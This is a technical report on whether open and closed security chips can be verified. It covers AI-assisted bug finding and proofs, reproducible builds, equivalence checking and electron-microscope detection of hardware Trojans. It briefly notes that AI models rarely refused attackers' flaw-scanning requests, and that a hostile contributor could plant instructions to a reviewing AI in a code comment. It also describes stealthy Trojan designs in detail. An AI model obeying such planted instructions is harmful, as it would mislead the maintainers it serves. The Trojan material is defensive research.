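*CHARGE* (Tan and Sturton, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to write security properties for three older competition chips. The model worked from MITRE's catalogue of hardware weaknesses because the chips had no security specification and their code might be wrong. The properties caught 27 of 42 known bugs and exposed a new one. In three cases they were correct where those written by human experts were not. The method does not cover 46 of the catalogue's 110 weaknesses, including side channels. *ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with GPT-5, which wrote correct properties for 33 of 48 weaknesses.

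A property can be difficult to prove even when it is obviously true. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each tick, wrapping from 6 back to 0. It can never reach 5, because it is always even. A common proof method checks whether a counter at any value other than 5 could be at 5 one tick later. The proof fails because the check includes 3, which leads to 5, even though the counter never reaches 3. An engineer can fix this by adding a helper property, "the counter is always even". The tool can prove the helper, since 0 is even and adding 2 keeps it even, and the helper rules out 3.

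Experienced engineers may need months to find the right helper assertions for a real design. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*. They tested the agents on 587 hard properties from 13 families of designs, including graphics chips and processors. The agents proved 80.5% of the properties on average across the families, while the best rival method proved 36.4%. The agents also proved all 104 properties of a production design with 68,400 lines of RTL. On the production designs, the commercial proof tool alone had not finished after 12 hours. With the agents' helper assertions, it typically finished in 7.3 minutes, not counting the time the agents took to find them.

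An agent's mistake in a helper property does little harm, because the proof tool checks every helper and rejects false ones. A badly chosen target property is more dangerous, because the tool may prove it and give the team false confidence. People wrote or reviewed all the target properties in this experiment. None of the designs was a root of trust, but most of OpenTitan's blocks are much smaller than the largest design the agents handled.

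AI agents have also written proofs about computations closer to those in a root of trust. *QiMeng-TheoremV* reports proofs that arithmetic circuits from manufactured chips match their reference models, on tasks where commercial checkers ran out of time. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an agent that wrote the proofs for an elliptic-curve cryptography library in 11.4 hours, for about $467, using specifications that people had supplied.

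### Attackers can run the same scan

Mjolnir's code is public, so attackers can run it on the published designs too. The models' own safeguards offered little protection, blocking or refusing a request only 11 times in 34 runs.

The variation between runs favours attackers, who may need only one usable flaw. In the five-run experiment, each run found on average about three issues that the other four missed. If a team scans its code four times and fixes everything it finds, a fifth scan by someone else will probably find more.

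Maintainers can look for flaws first, though. Three root-of-trust repositories run the AI tool Mjolnir on proposed changes, so maintainers can fix flaws before they reach the main code or a chip. Mjolnir has examined more than 800 changes in four months. Maintainers still need human reviewers, partly because a hostile contributor could hide instructions to the AI in a comment.

After tape-out, a public fix can harm owners of existing chips, because attackers can learn from it where to look, and a flaw in the boot ROM or RTL stays in those chips. MacDonald and colleagues found their 34 known bugs by reviewing 295 public code changes, and 29 had no public vulnerability record. An attacker could use an AI model to do the same search, while a chipmaker who follows only official advisories would miss those 29. Not all of them would be useful in an attack, since some concern unfinished features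 or extra layers of protection.

Keeping firmware source code secret gives limited protection, because AI can also analyse the compiled program. MacDonald and colleagues cite three AI systems, FirmAgent, LIVA and FirmHive, that look for flaws in the compiled firmware of internet-connected devices. These systems mostly find mistakes in input handling. Broken trust boundaries should be harder to find without the source and design documents. Closed RTL is better protected than closed firmware, because an attacker would first have to reconstruct the circuit from the chip.

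A company with a closed design can also use AI to scan its source code before tape-out, running the model on its own machines if the code must stay private. So AI review is not in itself a reason to publish a design, though publishing lets buyers run the scan too.

Later, better models will also be used to look for flaws in chips that ship today. Design teams can prepare by keeping the boot ROM small and scanning repeatedly for flaws with several models before they commit to manufacture. Ten Mjolnir runs with Flash on a codebase the size of Caliptra's runtime firmware would cost about $1,800.

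## Can an outsider rebuild a chip from its published source?

Scans, tests and proofs of published code apply to a chip only if the maker built the chip from that code. Software users can check a downloaded program against its source by compiling the source and comparing the two programs. Outsiders can do much the same with the boot ROM code of OpenTitan and Caliptra, but not with the circuits, because the design software and the factory's files are mostly closed. There are still ways to prove that a finished circuit computes what its source specifies.

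### Getting the same firmware twice

Two people who compile the same program often get slightly different files. The compiler may write the date or a folder name into the result, or process the source files in whatever order the disk lists them. A newer version of the compiler may also generate different instructions. Developers make a build reproducible by keeping the tools, the date and the other inputs the same.

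Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* tests whether coreboot, open-source firmware that starts a computer, can be rebuilt identically. The project builds each image twice, changing a few conditions between builds, and looks for differences. It uses the same compiler both times, so a compromised compiler could produce two identical, compromised images.

Signed firmware is harder to compare, because outsiders don't have the maker's private key and can't recreate the signature. Dasharo's *reproducible build verification* works through an example in which a laptop's official firmware file and the rebuilt one have different hashes. Dasharo's developers wrote a tool called romscope to compare files with embedded signatures.

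A boot ROM avoids this problem because nobody signs it.

### Matching a ROM to a chip

OpenTitan publishes the command that builds its ROM and prints the hashes. The test program *rom_e2e_self_hash_test.c* makes a chip hash its own ROM and compares the result with an expected value. It contains separate expected values for a simulation, an FPGA board and real silicon. The hash covers nearly the whole ROM, but not a small field that records the version and source revision.

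Applying this to a Chromebook is harder. The developers update the expected values whenever the ROM changes, and the file doesn't name the production chip its silicon value belongs to. An outsider would have to start from the branch for the first production chip. The test also has to run on the chip, and a locked chip runs only firmware its owner has signed. So outsiders can rebuild the ROM image, but they would probably need help from Google or Nuvoton to match it to a retail device.

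Caliptra makes the comparison easier. In April 2026 its developers merged *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py* (swenson, 2026), which lists the source revision and hashes of every official ROM and firmware release. An outsider with access to the chip's mailbox could proceed as follows:

1. Check out the source at the listed revision, build the ROM and compare its SHA-384 hash with the table. One release, 1.0.3, has no ready-made file to download, so the tool includes an option to build it from source.
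2. Choose the right variant. Each ROM comes with and without logging, and the two have different hashes.
3. Send the running chip the FW_INFO command. According to CHIPS Alliance's *runtime spec*, the reply includes the source revision of the chip's ROM and a SHA-256 hash.
4. Compare that hash with the SHA-256 value in the table.

The industry group controls the ROM and firmware in Caliptra 2.0, according to a CHIPS Alliance (2025) design conference presentation, and chipmakers are not supposed to write their own ROM. A chip that reports an unlisted hash therefore needs an explanation.

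The chip itself reports the hash, so a malicious chip could fake a match. The processor that passes on the FW_INFO reply could also alter it, because the reply has a checksum but no signature.

A chip may not run exactly what its ROM contains, even if nobody has tampered with it. The server maker Oxide (2021) studied the ROM of an NXP microcontroller and found an undocumented circuit that replaced parts of the ROM code with patches from flash memory during startup. NXP had added the circuit to fix bugs, but left it open to unprivileged programs, so an attacker could use it too. Someone who rebuilt that ROM perfectly would still not know which instructions the processor ran.

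The ROM also doesn't contain the keys that determine which firmware may start, so two chips with identical ROMs can accept firmware from different companies. OpenTitan stores these keys in one-time-programmable memory with a hash of all the key slots, and its specification requires the ROM to check the hash before using the keys. This check detects corrupted keys, but not whether the factory installed the wrong ones.

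If OpenTitan's hardware had a patching circuit like NXP's, a reviewer could find it in the public RTL. That helps only if the silicon matches the RTL, so someone would still have to check the physical circuits.

### What blocks a hardware rebuild

In June 2023 the project completed the digital design of the first OpenTitan chip and handed it over for layout and manufacture. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) notes that the design was public on GitHub, so outsiders could start from the same code as the manufacturer. They would soon get stuck:

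| Step | What an outsider usually lacks |
|---|---|
| Final RTL | The maker's own settings and replacement parts |
| Synthesis | A licence for the same EDA tool, its version and scripts, and the foundry's cell library |
| Memories | The memory generator, a program that produces a layout for each size of memory |
| Analogue parts | The circuits and layouts, which engineers draw largely by hand |
| Placement and routing | The tool's version, settings and random seed, and the foundry's design rules |
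| Late edits | A record of the changes that engineers made directly to the netlist or layout |
| Mask preparation | The shapes that the foundry adds or adjusts so that the pattern prints correctly |

The differences can begin before synthesis. Caliptra's release scripts calculate hashes of the RTL so that chipmakers and auditors can confirm they are using the official code, according to CHIPS Alliance's *caliptra infra*. But CHIPS Alliance's *integration spec* lets a chipmaker substitute its own clock-gating cells, which stop the clock in idle parts of the circuit to save power, and the official hash can't cover a part that the chipmaker supplies. Auditors can inspect that part, and Keysight's *Caliptra™️Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* explains that manufacturers must complete a trademark audit before they can claim to use Caliptra. But buyers who can't check the design by rebuilding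 it have to trust the auditor.

Placement differs between runs because there are too many possible arrangements for the tool to try them all. Instead, it starts with a rough arrangement and improves it step by step. A different random seed or a small change in the tool can put most cells in different places, even though both layouts work.

Late edits are hard to reproduce for a different reason. If engineers find a bug shortly before tape-out, they may fix it by rewiring a few gates by hand, because running the whole flow again could move thousands of cells and undo weeks of timing work. They should make the same fix in the RTL, but running the tools on the corrected RTL would produce a different layout.

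Most of these obstacles are commercial. If a maker published its scripts, versions and seeds, an outsider with the same licences and PDK could probably repeat much of the digital layout exactly. Few outsiders can get those licences, and the foundry's non-disclosure agreement would stop them from publishing the result.

### Different gates, same function

An outsider doesn't need an identical netlist to know that the netlist is right. Equivalence checking proves that two circuits compute the same function even if they use different gates. For example, the RTL might specify:

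`output = (a AND b) OR (a AND c)`

The synthesis tool can save a gate by building this:

`output = a AND (b OR c)`

If *a* is 0, both versions output 0. If *a* is 1, both output *b* OR *c*. They agree in all eight cases, although a hash comparison would fail.

A real chip has too many cases for a checker to list, so the checker connects the two outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. A solver then searches for a circuit input that makes the XOR gate output 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

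Chips also have registers, so the checker pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and compares the logic that calculates their next values. If both circuits start in the same state and the registers in each pair always get the same next value, the circuits will keep matching however long they run.

Equivalence checking is effective against hidden triggers. A malicious tool could add gates that release a key when a 64-bit input has one particular value. Random tests would almost never try that value, but an equivalence checker searches for any difference between the two designs, so it should report the value as a counterexample.

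Design teams already use these checks after synthesis and again after manual edits. A related check, layout versus schematic, extracts the transistors and wires from the GDSII layout and compares them with the netlist. Together, they can link the RTL to the file that goes to the factory. An outsider would still need the netlist, the layout and the cell library, which are usually confidential. But a maker could give an independent laboratory access under a non-disclosure agreement and let it publish the result and the hash of the file it checked. This would be less convincing than a public rebuild, but much easier to arrange.

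### What an equivalence proof can miss

An equivalence proof doesn't show that the RTL is correct, since the netlist will reproduce any bug in the RTL. The proof can also miss the loss of a security feature that has no effect in normal operation.

Earl Grey compares the results of two copies of the Ibex processor to detect glitches. Without a fault, the results never differ. A synthesis tool that saves space by merging duplicate logic could therefore remove the second copy and replace the comparison with a constant "no alert". The smaller circuit would compute the same function and could pass an equivalence check, but it would no longer detect glitches. Designers mark such logic so that the tools preserve it, and someone has to inspect the netlist to confirm that it is still there.

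Masking, which splits a secret into random-looking shares, has the same weakness. If the tool rearranges the gates, it may combine the shares earlier than the designer intended. The circuit still encrypts correctly, but it may leak the key through its power use.

Engineers also limit what the proof covers. They add the scan chain after writing the RTL, so the netlist has test wiring that the source lacks. To get a match, they set the checker to assume that test mode is off, so the proof could miss a backdoor that works only in test mode. For memories and analogue parts, the checker confirms that the outside wiring is correct but doesn't check the circuits inside.

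### The open route to silicon

Open tools and open factory files would remove many of the obstacles to a rebuild. Yosys handles synthesis, and OpenROAD, which began in 2018 with DARPA funding, handles placement and routing. Anyone can install a particular version of either tool and run it with the same settings and seed as the original build.

Three manufacturers have also released PDKs that don't require a non-disclosure agreement. SkyWater, an American foundry, opened its 130-nanometre kit with Google in 2020, and GlobalFoundries followed with a 180-nanometre kit in 2022. IHP, a German research institute, offers one at 130 nanometres. With such a kit, a design team can publish everything from the RTL to the GDSII file, and outsiders can repeat the build and compare the results, allowing for small differences such as the dates in GDSII files.

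Getting these designs manufactured has been less dependable than getting the files. Efabless, which organised shared production runs on the SkyWater process, closed in 2025, and its customers had to turn to other services. Huang estimated in *What It Is, Why I'm Doing It Now* (bunnie, 2026) that open silicon could need more than a decade to produce economically competitive chips.

The open processes are also far behind leading ones in density and speed. In SkyWater's high-density library, a simple two-input gate takes up about 3.75 square micrometres, so at most 267,000 fit in a square millimetre. That is about a million transistors, compared with roughly 200 million on 3-nanometre processes. Designs on the open processes typically run at tens of megahertz, or perhaps a hundred, while server processors run at several thousand.

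That could be acceptable for a root of trust on its own chip. Earl Grey runs at only 100 MHz, and even the full Caliptra subsystem, with 1.64 million gates, would cover about 6 square millimetres at SkyWater's density, not counting memories and space for wires. The designers would still need flash memory, tamper sensors and a source of random numbers, and open designs for these are scarce. Caliptra itself can't be made this way because it shares a piece of silicon with a server or graphics processor and has to use whatever manufacturing process that processor needs.

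Researchers have also used open tools on more advanced processes. *Open Se Cura* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework of the same name for building auditable roots of trust, which lets designers mix open and commercial tools. It reports measurements from a 16-nanometre chip that contained selected parts of OpenTitan. The team could use OpenROAD for the physical design, but needed closed tools for steps that had no open tool at 16 nanometres. The experiment shows that open layout software can handle parts of a real root of trust on a process far more advanced than 130 nanometres. Outsiders would still need the closed tools and the foundry's 16-nanometre files to rebuild the chip.

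### Baochip-1x and the claim about wires

Huang used TSMC's commercial 22-nanometre process for his Baochip-1x rather than wait for an open one. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild the chip, although they can read and simulate most of its logic.

Cost shaped much of the design. A set of masks at 22 nanometres is expensive, and Huang had raised no venture capital. Crossbar was already designing a security chip with a proprietary Arm processor and hired him to advise on open-source strategy. In return, he got permission to add his own processors and sell a version under his own brand. Processors take up only a few per cent of the chip's area, while memory and peripherals account for most of the cost. The same masks can therefore produce two products, depending on which processor is switched on.

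This gave Huang access to a full production line instead of a small experimental run. Vedhathiri, in *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip*, describes how the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference used the chip in its badge, and how owners could also inspect the chip with infrared light. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры на DEF CON бесплатно получат 27 тысяч железных ключей безопасности*, reported that attendees would receive 27,000 security keys based on the chip.

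Huang argues on bunniestudios that the closed parts of the chip are effectively "wires", because data should come out of them unchanged. Outsiders can't see inside these parts, but they can test whether the data that comes out matches what went in. He concedes that such tests can't rule out a backdoor.

The closed USB component is the physical interface, which converts between electrical signals and bits. It could corrupt or leak the data passing through it, but it doesn't control where data goes in memory, and software can encrypt sensitive traffic before it reaches the interface.

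The bus framework is a more serious gap. It carries data between the processor, the memory and the other blocks, along with the address where each piece belongs. Baochip's main security feature is a memory management unit, which gives every program its own area of memory. If the bus delivered a write to a different address, one program could change another's data even if the open memory management unit worked correctly. A maliciously designed bus could operate normally until it received a particular 64-bit value, and testing from outside would be very unlikely to expose the flaw.

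The Apple boot ROM attack shows that a block that only moves data, without calculating anything, can still give an attacker control of a device. The USB controller was supposed to move incoming packets into memory, but it moved some of them to the wrong place. The flaw Infosecurity Magazine describes was in a controller, not in the kind of physical interface that Baochip keeps closed, so Baochip doesn't necessarily have the same problem.

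The processor depends on the clock generator and voltage regulators, even though they don't carry data. A regulator with a hidden function could inject faults from inside the package.

Huang writes that everything on Baochip-1x that can compute on data is open to inspection. This is true of the parts in use, but the chip also contains Crossbar's Arm processor core, a closed design that can compute on data. Anyone relying on Huang's claim has to confirm that the core is off and that nothing can turn it back on.

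Huang's broader case for a mostly open chip is still strong. The usual alternative today is a security microcontroller whose processor and encryption circuits are secret too. The open parts have already allowed a reader to question the AES circuit, and anyone can check whether Baochip's four small PicoRV32 processors have the FENCE bug that AI agents found in that core. But calling the closed parts "wires" understates what they could do, especially the bus.

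### Compiling the processor at home

Precursor, an earlier handheld device from Huang, comes much closer to a hardware rebuild. Its processor runs on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, so the owner can compile the processor from source and load it onto the chip. Baochip's main processor is descended from Precursor's.

The owner of a Precursor can therefore change the processor, fix a bug in it or replace it. An attacker at the FPGA factory also faces a harder task than one at a factory that makes finished processors, because nobody knows when the FPGA is made which of its cells will later hold a secret key. The owner can also compile a new arrangement at any time, so it is difficult to design a Trojan that targets a particular register.

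The FPGA's own silicon is closed, though, and so is Vivado, the manufacturer's software that compiles the main processor. A backdoor in a fixed part of the FPGA, such as the circuit that loads the configuration, could work wherever the owner's design is placed. In 2020 researchers published Starbleed, a way to use that circuit to decrypt protected configurations on this generation of FPGAs, and the manufacturer could not repair chips already sold. The FPGA's flexibility also makes it slower. Precursor's processor runs at about 100 MHz, compared with 350 MHz for Baochip's.

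The Swedish company Tillitis avoids the closed compiler for its TKey, a USB security device built around a smaller FPGA. Its release notes (Tillitis, 2022) list the versions of Yosys and the open layout tool nextpnr in its build environment, so others can install the same ones. This makes the FPGA configuration much like reproducible firmware, although the FPGA itself is still another company's chip.

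The TROPIC01 is a secure element, a small chip that stores keys and resists tampering. Its maker, the Czech company Tropic Square, opens the design to audit, which is unusual for such a chip. But owners can't recompile its hardware as they can Precursor's, and they have to rely on a commercial factory, as with Baochip. The Trezor Safe 7, a cryptocurrency wallet, pairs the TROPIC01 with a closed secure element from Infineon, which is meant to protect users if either chip fails. For a buyer who can't completely verify any single chip, using two may be more practical.

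### When the tool is malicious

A perfect rebuild can still contain a backdoor that does not appear in the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a compiler that recognises the computer's login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone reading the login program's source would see nothing wrong.

A reader could still find the trick in the compiler's source, so Thompson added a second one. The compiler also detects when it is compiling its own source code, and inserts both tricks into the new version. The attacker can then delete them from the source, and the backdoor will survive every rebuild.

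In 2015, attackers circulated an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, that added malicious code to iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge.

David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for Thompson's attack that he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a compiler's source is public, but someone suspects the compiled version:

1. The tester compiles the public source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like an honest copy of the suspect, although the file looks different because the unrelated compiler chose other instructions.
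2. The tester uses this new copy to compile the same source again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect file. If the suspect is an honest compiler that originally compiled itself, the two files should match, bit for bit.

To survive this test, a backdoor would have to be in both compilers and work the same way in each.

A synthesis tool could carry out Thompson's attack on hardware by recognising a key register and adding gates that leak its contents. Chip designers can't apply Wheeler's test directly, because even two uncompromised synthesis tools will produce different netlists from the same RTL, but they can compare the netlists with an equivalence checker. If only one tool has added a trigger, the checker should find an input that makes the two netlists behave differently.

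A company could manufacture its chip from the commercial tool's netlist and use a netlist from Yosys, the open tool, only for comparison, so it wouldn't matter if the Yosys version was larger or slower. The Ibex project already includes scripts for synthesising its processor with Yosys. A complete root of trust would take more work, partly because Yosys doesn't support all of SystemVerilog.

The checker has to be independent too. If the same vendor supplies the synthesis tool and the checker, a single compromise could affect both. Some solvers can reduce this risk by writing a proof that a much smaller program can verify. Reviewers then have to trust only that program, which they can read in full. However, such proofs can become very large for a whole chip.

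Two tools still start from the same RTL and normally use the same description of the foundry's cells, so an error in the RTL or the cell description would affect both netlists. A malicious tool could also weaken the chip without adding anything, by removing the second copy of Ibex or rearranging the masking in the AES circuit. Because the chip's normal behaviour would not change, the two netlists would still be equivalent, and only a separate inspection of those protections or a physical attack on the finished chip would reveal the damage.

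## Can destructive imaging show that a chip matches its design?

Equivalence proofs and layout checks can show that the layout file sent to the foundry matches a chip's source code, but not that the finished chip matches the file. To check that, a laboratory can open a chip, photograph its circuits with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) and compare the images with the layout file. In the main public experiment, researchers found 37 of 40 deliberate changes this way, and a later team found the other three in the same images. But the inspection destroys the chip, and a careful attacker can make changes that don't appear in the images.

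### From a packaged chip to a labelled image

A chip's transistors sit at the bottom, beneath several layers of wires. A laboratory that wants to check the standard cells can therefore work from the back and avoid stripping the wires. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, worked roughly as follows:

1. Mill away most of the silicon from the back of the chip with a computer-controlled machine.
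2. Etch away the rest with a chemical, choline hydroxide, to expose the underside of the cells.
3. Photograph the surface with an SEM in thousands of overlapping tiles, and stitch them into one large image.
4. Line up the image with the layout file. The image is a mirror image because it shows the back, and small stitching errors distort it, so the software has to stretch it as well as shift it.
5. Cut out the picture of each standard cell and compare it with the type of cell that the layout puts there.

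In these pictures, vias (small vertical connections between layers) show up as bright dots. Most types of cell have their own pattern of vias.

Microscope time depends heavily on magnification. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times for a chip 1.5 millimetres square, made on a 130-nanometre process. Narrowing the field of view from 100 to 20 micrometres requires 25 times as many images, which at one combination of settings raises the total time from about 30 hours to almost 31 days.

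The laboratory also needs something to compare the images with. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, who developed an earlier version of this method, assumed that the user has a trusted layout or a trusted image of the chip. A second chip from the same foundry is a poor substitute because it may contain the same change. The layout is usually confidential, but the comparison doesn't need all of it. The public data from the experiment, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, includes only the outline of each cell and a code for its type. A chipmaker could release a similar file without revealing the inside of the foundry's cells. Outsiders would still need someone with access to the full layout to confirm that the reduced file matches it.

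Images taken from the back of a chip don't show whether its wiring matches the design. Checking the wiring requires a laboratory to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each one. According to ASM International, a society for materials engineers, analysts can then reconstruct the layout and netlist and compare both with the originals. Even a chip that nobody has tampered with won't match exactly. ASM International shows one comparison that flagged harmless filler shapes the foundry had added.

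Small differences like these can hide a real defect. ASM International (2026) describes a test on a chip with a known defect in its lowest metal layer. Imperfect alignment and ordinary variation in the shapes affected the comparison more than the defect did. The analysts eventually found the defect by looking only at places where the design has metal. This method can find a missing piece of wire, but it would miss a Trojan that adds a wire where the design has none.

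### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

Puschner and colleagues tested the cell comparison on four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so a "red team" altered copies of the layouts instead. This created a mismatch between chip and layout, as a Trojan would, and a "blue team" had to find the differences without knowing what to look for.

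The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four imitated replacing filler cells, which fill gaps in a layout and do no computing, with extra logic. The other six imitated swapping one logic cell for another of the same size. To find added logic, the blue team searched for vias where the layout had only filler. To find swaps, it compared each cell with one example of the same type from the same chip.

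| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area, in square millimetres | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Unaltered cells flagged | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
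| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team missed only three swaps, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. On the smallest chip, one speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells, so a clean room would help. A microscope built for photographing chips would also help.

These chips are about the size of a root of trust. Imaging the 28-nanometre chip took about 37 hours of microscope time per square millimetre. Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern process, so one microscope could image it in about nine hours at the same rate, though finer features would need more magnification. A whole graphics processor of 800 square millimetres would take more than three years. A laboratory could therefore check the Caliptra block in a large processor much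 more easily than the closed circuits around it, but those circuits can also undermine Caliptra's reports.

### Fifty pictures of the same cell

The three swaps may have been missed because the images of the 28-nanometre chip were noisier than the others. Another possible explanation is that its cells look more alike. If noise was the cause, a better microscope would solve the problem.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images. The first study had compared every cell with a single example, so any flaw in that example affected all the comparisons. Dorschel and colleagues instead lined up 50 examples of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so a speck of dust on one cell doesn't affect the reference pattern. They checked each pattern by eye and had to correct fewer than 10%. Types with only a few examples on a chip need more manual checking because there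 is little to average.

They scored the similarity of two patterns as the share of vias that match. For example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias in total, 12 of which match, so the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

The rule for raising an alarm also changed. The first study flagged a cell if it was a poor match for its own type. The new method flags a cell only if it matches another type clearly better than its own. Dust makes a cell a worse match for every type, so dust alone should rarely trigger an alarm.

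With these changes, the method found all 24 of the original swaps. The false alarms changed unevenly:

| False alarms when searching for swaps | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 65-nanometre images contain bright blemishes that the new software misidentified as vias. The older method had worked well on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods. The new analysis of the 28-nanometre chip took only about a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review.

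### XOR, XNOR and other look-alikes

The red team had chosen its swaps at random, but a real attacker would pick cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions.

In the 90-nanometre library, one XOR cell and one XNOR cell have their vias in the same places, even though the two gates always give opposite outputs. The only pair with identical via positions in the 40-nanometre library is a cell that supplies a constant 1 and one that supplies a constant 0. The 28-nanometre library has five such pairs, four of which consist of an inverter and a buffer (a cell that passes a signal on unchanged). The 65-nanometre library has none, but its most similar pairs score 0.97.

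Even the improved method can't reliably detect a swap within an identical pair. The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor core relies on this. It swaps only two or three cells, depending on the process, and alters the circuit that checks a program's privileges so that the check always passes. The replacement cells connect to the wires at the same points as the originals, so the wiring doesn't change.

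Dorschel and colleagues completed the layouts but never had the altered chips made. They could still judge how the swaps would look, because the public images already show nearly all of the cells involved. Their backdoor is always on, so a test in which an ordinary program attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that stayed hidden until the attacker activated it would need many more swaps.

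In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) wrote that they knew of no Trojan made by replacing existing logic that was both stealthy and controllable, meaning that the attacker can trigger it but testers and ordinary users are unlikely to. The Ibex backdoor is stealthy under a microscope but not controllable.

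### Keeping look-alikes out of the design

Sharper images would reduce false alarms, but they can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. A laboratory could also strip the chip from the front and photograph the lowest layer of wires. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to distinguish some pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nanometres. It would help little with the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nanometres, whose contacts are also in the same places.

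Smaller processes may make the problem worse. The average similarity between cells was 0.5 in the 28-nanometre library and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the other three. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they had only one library at 28 nanometres and none below it.

Designers can avoid the problem by telling the synthesis and layout tools not to use any cell that has a look-alike. They have to bar both cells in a pair, because if they barred only XNOR, an attacker could still replace one of the design's XOR cells with an XNOR without anyone seeing the difference. With both barred, the attacker can still take an XNOR from the foundry's library, but it won't resemble any cell in the design.

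Dorschel and colleagues barred nine types of cell from their 28-nanometre Ibex design, which increased the area by only 0.013% and the power by 0.022%, with a timing penalty of 0.047%. If the PDK gives the position of each via, a design team can find the look-alike cells in its library without photographing a chip. Barring them seems worthwhile for any root of trust, but the team has to do it before tape-out, because chips made from a design that uses look-alikes will always be harder to inspect.

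### Changes that leave every shape alone

An attacker inside the foundry can also alter a transistor by changing its dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to the silicon. Depending on the dopant, the current in that region consists mainly of negative electrons or positive "holes". *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) showed that using the wrong dopant in parts of an inverter can make it always output 1. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay as designed.

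They applied the idea to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The last stage of this generator holds a secret 128-bit key and a secret 128-bit counter, and produces each random number by encrypting the counter with AES. The Trojan fixes all but *n* of these 256 bits at values the attacker knows. If *n* is 32, the attacker has to try about 4.3 billion possibilities to predict a 128-bit random number, which is easy for a computer.

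The output still looks random because AES scrambles even a simple counter thoroughly. The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and the standard NIST suite of statistical tests. A chip with this Trojan could generate keys that its owner believes are secure but the attacker can guess.

Becker and colleagues thought that checking the dopants across a large modern chip was impractical. Within a year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an SEM can tell types of doping apart by their brightness, using a test chip that relied on dopant changes to resist copying. The laboratory has to photograph the layer of contacts just above the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wires.

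So an SEM can detect doping Trojans, but detecting them costs more than detecting swapped cells. ASM International (2025) describes a similar technique for 10-nanometre chips. Analysts thin the silicon to less than 5 micrometres and use differences in brightness to find the large doped regions around the transistors. Checking every transistor on such a chip would require much finer work. Dorschel and colleagues left doping out of their study because they expected uniform, high-quality images of a whole chip to be expensive.

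### What a hostile foundry could still do

A wholly hostile foundry could swap cells and also change the doping, the wires and the manufacturing steps. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against an attacker with no restrictions.

Designers can at least make some attacks harder. To add a circuit, the foundry needs free space for it and a route to a security-critical wire. Trippel and colleagues examined more than 60 layouts and measured how much room each left for known Trojans. Some defences, such as packing the cells more tightly, reduced that room, but attackers still had from tens to thousands of ways to insert a Trojan. Designers can also put filler cells in the gaps, but *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can usually remove those without disrupting the chip.

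Imaging works well against this attack, since Puschner and colleagues found all 16 of the added cells. If the designers have also barred look-alikes, an attacker can evade inspection from the back only by tampering with the wires or the doping. A hostile foundry could do either, and a laboratory can check for both, but only with the slower methods.

The foundry could also put a Trojan in only some of the chips and hope that the laboratory examines the others.

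### How many chips to destroy

Suppose a fraction *f* of a large delivery contains a Trojan, and the buyer picks *n* chips at random and destroys them. Each chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean, so the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one altered chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table shows how many chips the buyer has to destroy, assuming that imaging always recognises an altered chip.

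| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The top row applies to an attacker who alters the layout file before the foundry makes its masks, the kind of attack Dorschel and colleagues studied. Every chip from those masks has the same Trojan, so imaging one is enough, and a few more guard against dust or a botched preparation. To alter only some of the chips, an attacker would normally need an expensive second set of masks or have to slip altered chips into the delivery later.

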